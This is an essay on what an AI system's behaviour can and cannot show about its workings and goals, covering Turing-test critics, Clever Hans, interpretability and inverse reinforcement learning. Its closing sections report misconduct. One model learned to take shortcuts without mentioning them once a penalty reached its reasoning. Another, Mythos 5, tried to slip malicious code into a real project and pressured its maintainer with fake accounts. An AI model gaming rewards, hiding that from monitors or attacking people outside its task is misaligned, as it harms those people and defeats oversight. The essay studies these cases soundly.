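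He advised researchers to stop trying to make machines imitate humans. A machine could say openly that it was a computer and still talk well about poetry or marriage, as an unmarried priest can advise couples. He suggested that programs instead try to prove new theorems worth publishing, which AI systems have since done.

Thirteen years later, machines with no human body were passing indistinguishability tests. Asking about human experiences did little to help Jones and Bergen's interrogators, and the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study could barely tell machines' word associations from people's.

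But none of these interrogators used French's method, which compares many answers with a profile. A 2025 study by Nadler and colleagues, which Rapaport cites, comes closer by comparing the colours that people and a GPT model associated with words. Colour-blind people and people with normal colour vision gave very similar answers. The model was consistent, but its associations differed considerably from those of both groups. Rapaport also cites Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), who found that software could still tell language models' imitations of social media posts from real ones, especially by their emotional tone.

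French was therefore wrong that ordinary interrogators would keep catching machines, though he may still be right about prepared interrogators. His explanation looks weaker, because machines can learn from text many of the associations that he thought only experience could supply. When software caught GPT-5 in Zhao and colleagues' study, the clues included punctuation and typing errors, not anything about how it feels to have a mouth or a foot.

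### A lifetime of letters

Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, argues that it is a mistake to treat the test as a party game. He asks us to imagine a pen pal with whom we have exchanged letters all our lives. We would conclude that they had a mind without ever seeing them. If the pen pal turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion for that reason alone. Fooling 70% of people once has no scientific value, he says, because the goal is a machine with the full human ability, which could convince any judge for a lifetime.

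Letters are still only part of what people can do. If you enclosed a flower with a birthday letter, a pen pal who was only a computer could not tell you its colour. Harnad therefore proposes a Total Turing Test, which also covers seeing, moving and handling things. It sits in the middle of a scale that he sets out in *Minds, Machines and Turing*:

| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
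| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess |
| T2 | Everything a person can do in writing, for a lifetime |
| T3, the Total Turing Test | Everything a person can do in the world, for a lifetime |
| T4 | All of that, and the workings of the nervous system |
| T5 | All of that, down to the physical material |

A fifteen-minute chat, however convincing, is at the bottom of this scale. Models that describe a photograph of the flower can handle Harnad's example, but they are a long way from T3.

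He goes beyond letters for two reasons. He accepts Searle's Chinese room as a good argument against a program that only manipulates symbols, even one that could write letters for a lifetime. He also thinks a system's words get their meaning through its dealings with the things they stand for, and that otherwise the meaning is only in the reader's mind.

Harnad stops at T3 because of another thought experiment. Suppose you learn today that nine friends you have known for forty years are all man-made. Three match people only in what they do (T3), three also match people in their inner workings, and three match people down to the molecules. Harnad expects you to say that none of them could safely lose their civil rights.

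The argument depends heavily on the forty years of friendship, and nobody can wait that long before deciding how to treat a machine. Harnad also concedes to the sceptic that no test, at any level, can show whether something has a mind. But he denies that we have any better grounds for believing that other people have minds.

French thinks Harnad's stricter test, which requires a body, is pointless because written conversation alone already reveals whether the candidate has a human body. The success of language models favours Harnad, because if machines can learn from text how people talk about their bodies, a test that requires one is harder to pass than a written test.

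### Credulous and incredulous judges

Rapaport (January 2026) defends judging intelligence by output now that many people talk to language models every day. He says that we do not judge people's intelligence by looking at how their neurons fire. He compares saying that a language model only predicts the next word to saying that, when he writes an essay, he is only firing neurons, although he is doing both.

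Rapaport sees a difficulty in Turing's sonnet conversation, where the interrogator asks the witness why it chose a word. A model's explanation of its own choice may be a story made up afterwards, and so may a person's. Some patients who have had surgery to disconnect the two halves of their brain confidently give false reasons for what they do. He concludes that researchers should study both what models say and the processes that produce it.

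Rapaport divides judges into credulous ones, who have an ordinary conversation and notice nothing wrong, and incredulous ones, who probe for what is missing. The credulous judge compares the machine with ordinary people, while the incredulous judge compares it with an ideally intelligent person. On Rapaport's account, models have passed with the general public but not with most experts. Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines, so he would have counted the public's verdict.

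Rapaport lists eighteen things an incredulous judge might look for, including carrying out plans of one's own, revising beliefs, caring about truth and having a model of the world. He warned that parts of the list might already be out of date because models were improving so fast. By late 2026, models working as agents were planning and finishing long software projects. Comparing a system with an ideal person also repeats the double standard Turing complained about, since plenty of people are careless about truth and slow to revise their beliefs, and nobody doubts that they think. Rapaport softens this by saying that a system need not have every item, or have any of them to the fullest degree.

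Rapaport thinks that what people do with models' answers matters more than whether the models are really intelligent. We can hardly avoid treating a model as something with beliefs and aims, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, but we don't have to believe what it tells us. When Rapaport searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary merged two men with the same name, describing Grier as a comedian and an associate professor of science and technology policy. The wording gave no sign of the mistake, and Rapaport found it only by checking.

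## What does matching behaviour leave open about how a system works?

Rapaport caught the mistake about David Alan Grier by checking the answer. But checking a correct answer does not show how the system reached it, and a method that works on one question may fail on the next. Block's lookup machine is an imaginary example, and there are also real ones, such as the horse Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

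In 1904 newspapers ran many stories about Hans, a Berlin horse that answered questions by tapping his foot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him much as one teaches a child. Hans seemed to add, read, tell the time and pick out the note that spoiled a chord, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Many people suspected secret signals but disagreed about what they were. One blamed von Osten's hat, another his coat, and a third the hand he put in his carrot pocket.

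Some people had noticed that Hans did badly when the questioner did not know the answer. His admirers said the sensitive horse could tell when a questioner was ignorant and lost respect for him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, describes how he tested this. He alternated questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers he did not, so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the difference. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

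| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. In earlier tests with smaller blinders, nobody could be sure in 39 of 108 cases whether Hans had peered round the edge. Von Osten counted these as tests in which Hans could not see, which gave the misleading result that Hans got about half of his answers right without seeing the questioner.

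The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner leant forward slightly without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a fraction and Hans stopped. Pfungst found that he could get any answer he liked by making the movements on purpose, without asking a question.

As long as the questioner stood in view and knew the answer, "Hans can add" and "Hans watches the questioner" predicted the same taps, so no number of successful shows could favour one explanation over the other. The same problem arises with any limited set of observations. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 fit the rule "double the last one", which gives 32 next. They are also the greatest number of pieces you can cut a circle into by joining one, two, three, four and five points on its edge with straight lines, but six points give 31. Matching behaviour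 in the cases tested leaves open which mechanism produced it, and the mechanism determines what happens in the next case.

Pfungst could tell the two explanations apart without looking inside the horse, by testing Hans where they would give different results. We can therefore learn a good deal about a mechanism from behaviour if we have a rival explanation in mind and choose the questions accordingly. Hans also had a real ability to respond to movements so slight that people watching Pfungst closely never noticed them. But that ability did not help him with arithmetic once the questioner was out of sight.

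### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried something similar with a neural network. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to other tasks. Its makers hope that in learning to predict the data, the network will also pick up the structure behind them. Vafa and colleagues compare this to the step from Kepler, who found the shapes of the planets' orbits, to Newton, who explained them with a law that also applied to many other things.

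Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets moving round a star and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each next position. On orbits that were not in its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. Its average squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

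Then they gave it a new task. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its star is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that predicted orbits by keeping track of masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn to give the force. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

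They repeated the exercise on 10,000 simulated solar systems, then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program returned five different formulas for five samples of the network's predictions, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law all five times.

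All five formulas describe the same network's predictions at different randomly chosen points, and a formula search will return something different each time if the numbers follow no simple rule. The formulas therefore probably do not mean that the network had learned five laws, but its predictions did not follow Newton's law either.

The comparison was also unequal, because the simple method received the masses and the network had to work from positions. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the network could not have learned that mass from them. To make up for this, Vafa and colleagues included the true force at two moments of each test orbit in the further training, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body's motion depends noticeably on the other. The search then gave m₁ ÷ e<sup>r</sup>.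 In this formula the force weakens with distance, as it should, but at the wrong rate, and one of the masses is missing.

Three large language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also took a test. They received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although the training data for such models includes a great deal about Newton. The test covered only five solar systems, and stronger models have appeared since.

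Other networks have done better. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that nobody knew why the 2025 network had failed, and looks for the reason in inductive bias, the kinds of pattern a learner tends to find when many would fit its data.

### One picture from two networks

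The orbit network's weakness showed up on a new task. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give practically the same output for every possible input.

Each network draws a single picture of a skull. It takes a point's position and distance from the centre and outputs the point's colour, so the finished picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next set. Nobody set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights, and trained it by the usual method to copy the skull.

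Researchers could also display the activity of each artificial neuron as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and lasted to the end, and different neurons handled the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the layers before the last one showed a patchwork with no symmetry, and the skull appeared only at the output.

When Kumar and colleagues gradually changed single weights in the bred network, the mouth opened wider or one eye winked, but the picture was still a skull. Similar changes in the trained network, whose skull they call an "imposter", produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but published the full set.

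This is a small, real example of what Block described, two systems that behave identically but process information differently. Nobody would call either network intelligent, so the example does not settle whether the difference matters for intelligence. It does not matter to someone who only wants a picture of a skull, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it matters when a network has to learn something new or apply what it has learned to an unfamiliar case, because a network that draws the two halves separately has to learn every change twice.

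Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault, but the evidence for this is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three attempts out of three, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. That suggests it used different methods for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that the newer model may have acquired one general method for adding, or may have separate methods that now cover more cases, and that its correct answers are consistent with both explanations.

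### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Finding out which explanation is right requires examining the model itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. They traced which features influenced which on the way to an answer, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

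When Claude added 36 and 59, two processes ran side by side. One estimated the answer as "near 92". The other used only the last digits and a stored fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this standard school method in their trace. They attributed the mismatch to the model learning to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learning to do sums separately, without anyone describing a method to it. GPT-5's account of how it recognised human answers was similarly unreliable, and both cases support Rapaport's worry about explanations made up afterwards.

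The two methods could give different answers in new cases. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a model that combined an estimate with the last digit would be right only when its estimate was within five of the true answer.

### When a network does contain a model of its task

Other results from the same study count against the view that language models are merely collections of tricks. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers Austin. It might have memorised this, but the trace showed Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered Sacramento. So Claude did use Texas to reach its answer, although a shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

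The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical observation or the year in a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Working out the year means adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Kumar and colleagues found this kind of reuse in the bred skull but not in the trained one. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the model also uses the same features for "small" and "opposite" in English, French and Chinese, and larger models share more of their features between languages.

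Kumar and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello kept track of the whole board. But a later analysis found that it did so with many narrow rules, some applying to a single square, where a person would use one general rule.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks, which chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network had kept only as much of the board as its original task required. But learning to predict moves also helped with a different task. One type of network, when trained to say which player had more pieces, was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves and 75% if it had not. Whether these networks "know" the board is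 therefore a matter of degree.

### Fair and unfair tests

A sceptic who counts these failures against machines also has to ask whether the tests were fair. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that performance can understate competence as well as overstate it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float, the babies stared longer at those than at objects resting on a surface. They had expected the objects to fall, and dropped their toys because they could not yet control their hands.

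Firestone argues that researchers should give machines the same consideration, and describes three ways to do this with image-recognition programs. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a photograph of a cat that are too small for people to see can make a program label it a dog, and many researchers took this as proof that programs see quite differently from us. One team made the programs view pictures through a model of the human retina. The changes that still fooled the programs also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

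Another way to compare people and machines is to give people the same limits as the machine. Some programs that must choose from a fixed list of labels call a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle". When Firestone and a colleague had people choose from a short list too, their choices matched the program's more often than chance would predict.

The third is to fit the task to the person or program taking it. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain size, and then they suddenly can't. Programs seemed to get worse gradually when researchers used pieces chosen to suit people, but the programs also failed suddenly when the pieces were chosen to suit them.

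Testing people and machines under equal conditions can also confirm that a difference between them is real. Nine image networks were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than guessing after a million. Limits on visual acuity or on the choice of answers could not explain that gap.

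A related mistake is to compare a machine with an idealised person. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, and Rapaport's incredulous judge risks making the same mistake.

Firestone's argument also bears on the orbit network. A fielder can run to where a ball will land without being able to say what force is acting on it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network examples of the new task rather than asking it to state a law. Still, a little extra training may be a poor way to reveal what a network has learned, and only examining its insides could show whether it represented masses and distances without using them.

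### How much can inspection settle?

Such examinations are still very incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they published the successes. Even in these cases, they say, they captured a small part of what the model was doing, and they studied a copy that only approximates the original.

Researchers have since become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but now concentrates on safety research that could produce useful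 results within six to eighteen months. A complete account has proved hard to get, but researchers have had more success turning a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic uses monitors that draw on such tools, though Lindsey does not think them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Lindsey also explains that outside observation is becoming less informative because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

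What researchers find inside a model also needs interpreting. A common method is to train a simple program, called a probe, to read a fact from a network's internal activity, such as which Othello squares are occupied. Vafa and colleagues note that if a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. Swapping Texas for California inside a model is better evidence of use, because it changes the answer. The tools that turn activity into text need correcting too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one that discards the sources of its noisiest readings and filters out spurious words. The improved tool is more reliable, but it depends on someone deciding which readings are spurious.

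Firestone warns that examining a network's insides does not avoid the problem of unequal conditions. Researchers who visualised how networks represent altered pictures concluded that machine and human perception were clearly at odds. Firestone says this was literally true but did not explain why the two differed, and that much of the progress on that question came from behavioural experiments. He recommends using both kinds of evidence.

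Researchers can also agree on what happens inside a model but disagree about how to interpret it. Kumar and colleagues cite Claude's estimate of "near 92" as a sign that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one proper method. Lindsey and colleagues, who made the discovery, emphasise that the model uses the same addition features in a wide range of situations. Both descriptions fit the trace, and a more detailed trace would not settle the disagreement unless people first agreed on what counts as knowing how to add.

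## Can behaviour show what a system is meant to accomplish?

Someone could know every step by which a machine adds and still not know what the adding is for. Words on a screen do not settle what the writer is trying to do either. In Turing's parlour game, the man and the woman can both type "I am the woman", though he is trying to mislead the interrogator and she is trying to help.

A system's purpose can mean what its designers built it to do or the aim, if there is one, that best explains its conduct, and these may differ. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles. Nobody could have learned from watching the boat that its designers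 wanted it to race.

### Beaks and feathers

Hayes and Ford object to the Turing test partly because it misdescribes what useful machines are for, and they compare artificial intelligence with artificial flight to explain why. Early inventors copied birds. Some fixed beaks to their machines, and a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design still recommended flapping wings. Hayes and Ford think this was reasonable while nobody knew how birds flew, since a copy might show which features mattered. Builders made progress when they gave up imitation and pursued functional goals. The Wright brothers treated lift, stability, control and the ratio of power to weight as separate problems and solved them one at a time, with the help of box kites and launch catapults. Experiments with artificial flyers led to the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, and only then could people recognise it in a gull's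 wing.

An aeroplane can fly at three times the speed of sound, but it can't land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea. It would fail a test of passing for a bird because it lacks abilities its passengers don't need. Whitby adds that we use flight for some purposes birds never had, such as controlling a spacecraft as it re-enters the atmosphere.

Hayes and Ford say that our most useful programs are often valuable "exactly by virtue of their lack of humanity". In the 1990s critics called expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge in a narrow field, "brittle" because they worked only in that field, though hardly anyone would criticise another machine for doing only its intended job. Cameras and battery chargers contained techniques from AI research, but the field got little credit for them because the devices did not seem human.

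A machine that wins Turing's game, by contrast, has to hide its strengths and make the human witness look like the machine. Hayes and Ford mention a winner of the Loebner contest that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human typing speed. Tricks like this are behind their "con artist" charge. Whitby likewise complains that work on the game produces "intellectual statues" when we need "intellectual tools".

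Language models have made part of this argument look wrong. Hayes and Ford thought a truly human-like program would be nearly useless, and Whitby thought imitating people was a poor route to useful AI. But language models learn to predict human writing, which is a kind of imitation, and they can write software and prove theorems. Their makers built them before anyone had worked out a theory that explains intelligence as aerodynamics explains flight.

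Imitating people has been more a way of building language models than their purpose. Companies sell them mainly as assistants, and people value them for things no human assistant could do, such as reading a long report in seconds. GPT-4.5's success with a persona prompt shows how well it can follow an instruction to seem human, but not what OpenAI built it for.

### What a cash register is for

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave a standard account of what it takes to explain an information-processing system. He distinguished three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, including how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The hardware level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr argued that nobody could understand bird flight by studying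 feathers alone, because feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

His main illustration was a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. It may do this with decimal digits and carrying or with binary numbers, and engineers can build either version from cogs or from chips. To explain why it adds, and does not multiply, say, Marr looked at what shoppers would think fair:

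- Buying nothing should cost nothing.
- The order in which the cashier enters the goods should not affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately should not affect it either.
- Someone who buys an item and returns it should end up having paid nothing.

These requirements do not quite define addition, although Marr held that they do. A register that cubed each price, added the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all four, and would charge £1.26 for two £1 loaves. To rule it out, we need a further requirement that two loaves cost twice as much as one. All five requirements come from facts about shopping, which nobody could learn from the machine alone.

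A customer who collected thousands of receipts could become confident that a shop's cash register adds, but the receipts would not show why the shop has one. James Ritty, a saloon keeper in Ohio, patented an early cash register in 1879 because he wanted to stop his staff pocketing the takings. A shop might use the same machine to work out bills, keep track of stock or check on its cashiers, and the receipts could be identical in each case. To learn the register's purpose, one would have to look at who installed it and what they do with the totals.

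Without knowing a system's purpose, an observer may not even be able to tell which of its outputs are mistakes. Suppose a cash register takes 5% off any bill over £200. Someone who has seen only smaller bills would think it simply adds prices. When it charges £285 for a £300 bill, they can't tell from the figure alone whether it is broken or correctly applying a discount. The wrong sum in Turing's sample conversation is ambiguous in the same way, since a wrong answer may be the right output for a machine meant to pass for a human.

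### Two goals and one set of choices

Often nobody can ask the designers what a system is meant to do, and a trained system may have picked up an aim they never intended, as the boat did. Whitby suggests that any intelligent thing must be able to form "clearly discernible goals", an ability the Turing test does not check. But it is hard to discern a system's goals from its behaviour.

Researchers have a mathematical version of the problem. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing it might do in each situation, and learns to behave so as to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to recover the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) and pointed out that many reward functions always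 fit. One of them is a constant. If every step earns the same reward *c*, and each later step counts for a fraction γ (gamma) of the one before, then any course of action whatever earns

*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c* ÷ (1 − γ)

A constant reward function gives every outcome the same value, so every course of action is equally good and any behaviour is consistent with the agent's not caring what happens. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out constant reward functions, but the preference comes from the researchers rather than the data.

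More realistic goals can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose a program books train tickets for an office. Its users believe it looks for the shortest journey, but its maker earns a commission on each ticket, and the program may be looking for the largest commission. On the first three trips the program chooses the express, which could serve either goal.

| Trip | Express | Stopping train | Shortest journey | Largest commission |
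|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours, £6 commission | 3 hours, £4 | Express | Express |
| 2 | 1.5 hours, £5 | 2.5 hours, £3 | Express | Express |
| 3 | 4 hours, £12 | 5 hours, £9 | Express | Express |
| 4 | 2 hours, £5 | 3 hours, £8 | Express | Stopping train |

Both goals predict everything the program did on the first three trips. Their predictions would match for a thousand more if the express always paid the larger commission, but they differ on the fourth trip.

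There are also countless goals in between. Suppose the program scores each train as

commission − *w* × hours

where *w* is how many pounds of commission it would give up to save the passenger an hour. Every value of *w* from zero upwards picks the express on the first three trips. On the fourth, the express scores 5 − 2*w* and the stopping train 8 − 3*w*, so the program takes the stopping train if *w* is below £3 and the express if it is above. The fourth choice rules out a range of goals, but it still leaves plenty of others.

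### Wanting the opposite and failing

The ticket example assumes that the program always picks the best option by its own standard. If it can make mistakes, the fourth trip is weaker evidence of its goal. A program that took the stopping train may have been meant to find the shortest journey but misread the timetable.

People often make systematic mistakes. They forget, lose patience and fear losses more than they value equal gains. A common method in inverse reinforcement learning allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e<sup>value</sup>, so they are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. If someone takes the slow train nine times in ten, the estimate is that they value it more than the fast one by about 2.2 units (the natural logarithm of 9). But this method treats repeated errors as preferences, so the estimate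 is wrong if they want to get home quickly and keep misreading the same line of the timetable.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could conclude without knowing how rational somebody is. They describe a person as a pair, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, with all its biases and blunders. The observer sees only the conduct, π, and looks for pairs such that

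*p*(*R*) = π

They prove that any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

When many explanations fit, people usually choose the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule fails when we try to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They treat each explanation as a pair, made up of what the person wants and how they act on it, and measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would print a description of the thing. The behaviour can be worked out from a pair in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than that. One describes a person who wants nothing and simply does what they do. Another describes a person who wants points and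 gets one for doing exactly what they do. A sensible explanation has to describe the person's tastes and their particular failings separately, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will be longer than the absurd ones.

Preferring the simpler account also fails to separate a sensible account of someone's behaviour from its opposite. Someone who takes a fairly short route may want a short journey and plan fairly well, or may want the longest possible journey and reliably choose the worst plans for getting it. Turning one account into the other takes only two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the way of choosing plans, so they are about equally simple.

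The length of a description depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language with a one-symbol name for the true account. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, so part of the argument is informal.

This is not a problem for someone who only wants to predict what a person will do, since all the pairs predict the same behaviour. Dennett, who treats ascribing goals as a stance that observers adopt, might be satisfied with that. But which pair is correct matters to someone who wants to help, because a helper who wrongly thinks that you want long journeys will book them for you.

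Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that shows how much a helper risks when it cannot tell a goal from its opposite. Let *D* be the gap between the best and the worst the helper could do on a given goal, and suppose its plan falls short of the best by *x*. Under the opposite goal, best and worst change places, so the same plan falls short by *D* − *x*. At least one of these shortfalls must be half of *D* or more, so the helper risks at least half of the worst possible loss, whatever plan it follows.

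### When a penalty reaches the words

In October 2026 Google reported a case in which two goals diverged during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's account of how it tested its new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

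Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, as the boat did. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In one small run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the finished work became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

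Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, say from 100 to 126. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The developers wanted a model that did not take shortcuts. A model that still takes them but has stopped writing about them can look the same to someone who reads only its reasoning. Training makes penalised outputs less likely, and here some of those outputs were words about shortcuts, so the model could have stopped mentioning them without intending to hide anything.

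### Calling an act harmful and doing it

The other case occurred in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of several models. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, went beyond the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

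One explanation was that the model had misunderstood the situation, as its reasoning had described the maintainer as a made-up character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation with simulated responses in place of the real internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes on its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or stopped and asked it about the situation.

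After about four additions, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in circumstances where they answered that the attack was harmful. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

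The model's answers suggest that it aims to avoid hurting people, but its conduct suggests that it aims to finish its task. An interrogator who could only converse with the model would have seen only the answers, so a conversation is a narrow sample of behaviour even when the answers are excellent.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe the model's thinking as "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one that turned up favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable for the model to carry on. They think the bias comes from a pull towards completing tasks, but admit this is hard to establish. They also suggest that the model's safety training may carry over well to answering questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. If so, the two kinds of behaviour may not share a single aim.

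### Varying the situation

A strong reply is that observers should watch more, and in more varied conditions. In the ticket example, we can set up new choices instead of waiting for a fourth trip. If we know that *w* is between £0 and £16 an hour, we can offer the program two trains it would value equally if *w* were £8, and its choice will show which half of the range *w* is in. Four choices, each splitting the remaining range in half, narrow *w* to a £1 range. Pfungst used the same approach with Clever Hans when he chose questions for which the rival explanations predicted different answers.

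Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh gave a general version in 2016. An observer who can watch a perfectly rational agent in every possible environment can work out its goals, except for details that make no difference to its choices, such as whether it scores outcomes out of 10 or out of 100. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this result, but their objection concerns agents that may not be rational. Their observer starts with complete knowledge of the person's conduct and still cannot tell a mistake from a preference, so further observation would not help.

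Observers can fill that gap with assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative", and note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so we must already share some of them. For the ticket program, a modest assumption is enough: that it uses the same skill whether or not the commissions are equal. If it always finds the fastest train when they are equal, it can evidently read a timetable, so misreading is a poor explanation when it books a slower train that pays more. Most people would grant the assumption, though they have not observed that it holds. An engineer could also look for the commission in the program's code, but this kind of inspection is only partly possible with trained networks.

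AISI's replay shows both the uses and the limits of varied observation. By changing the model's notes, the researchers made it much harder to attribute the attack to a lack of information. They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver an attack on someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. In their reasoning, however, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or outside the task. If those reasons are accurate, the two models would behave differently once the obstacles were gone. But the models wrote those reasons themselves, and Google's training run shows how such writing can mislead.

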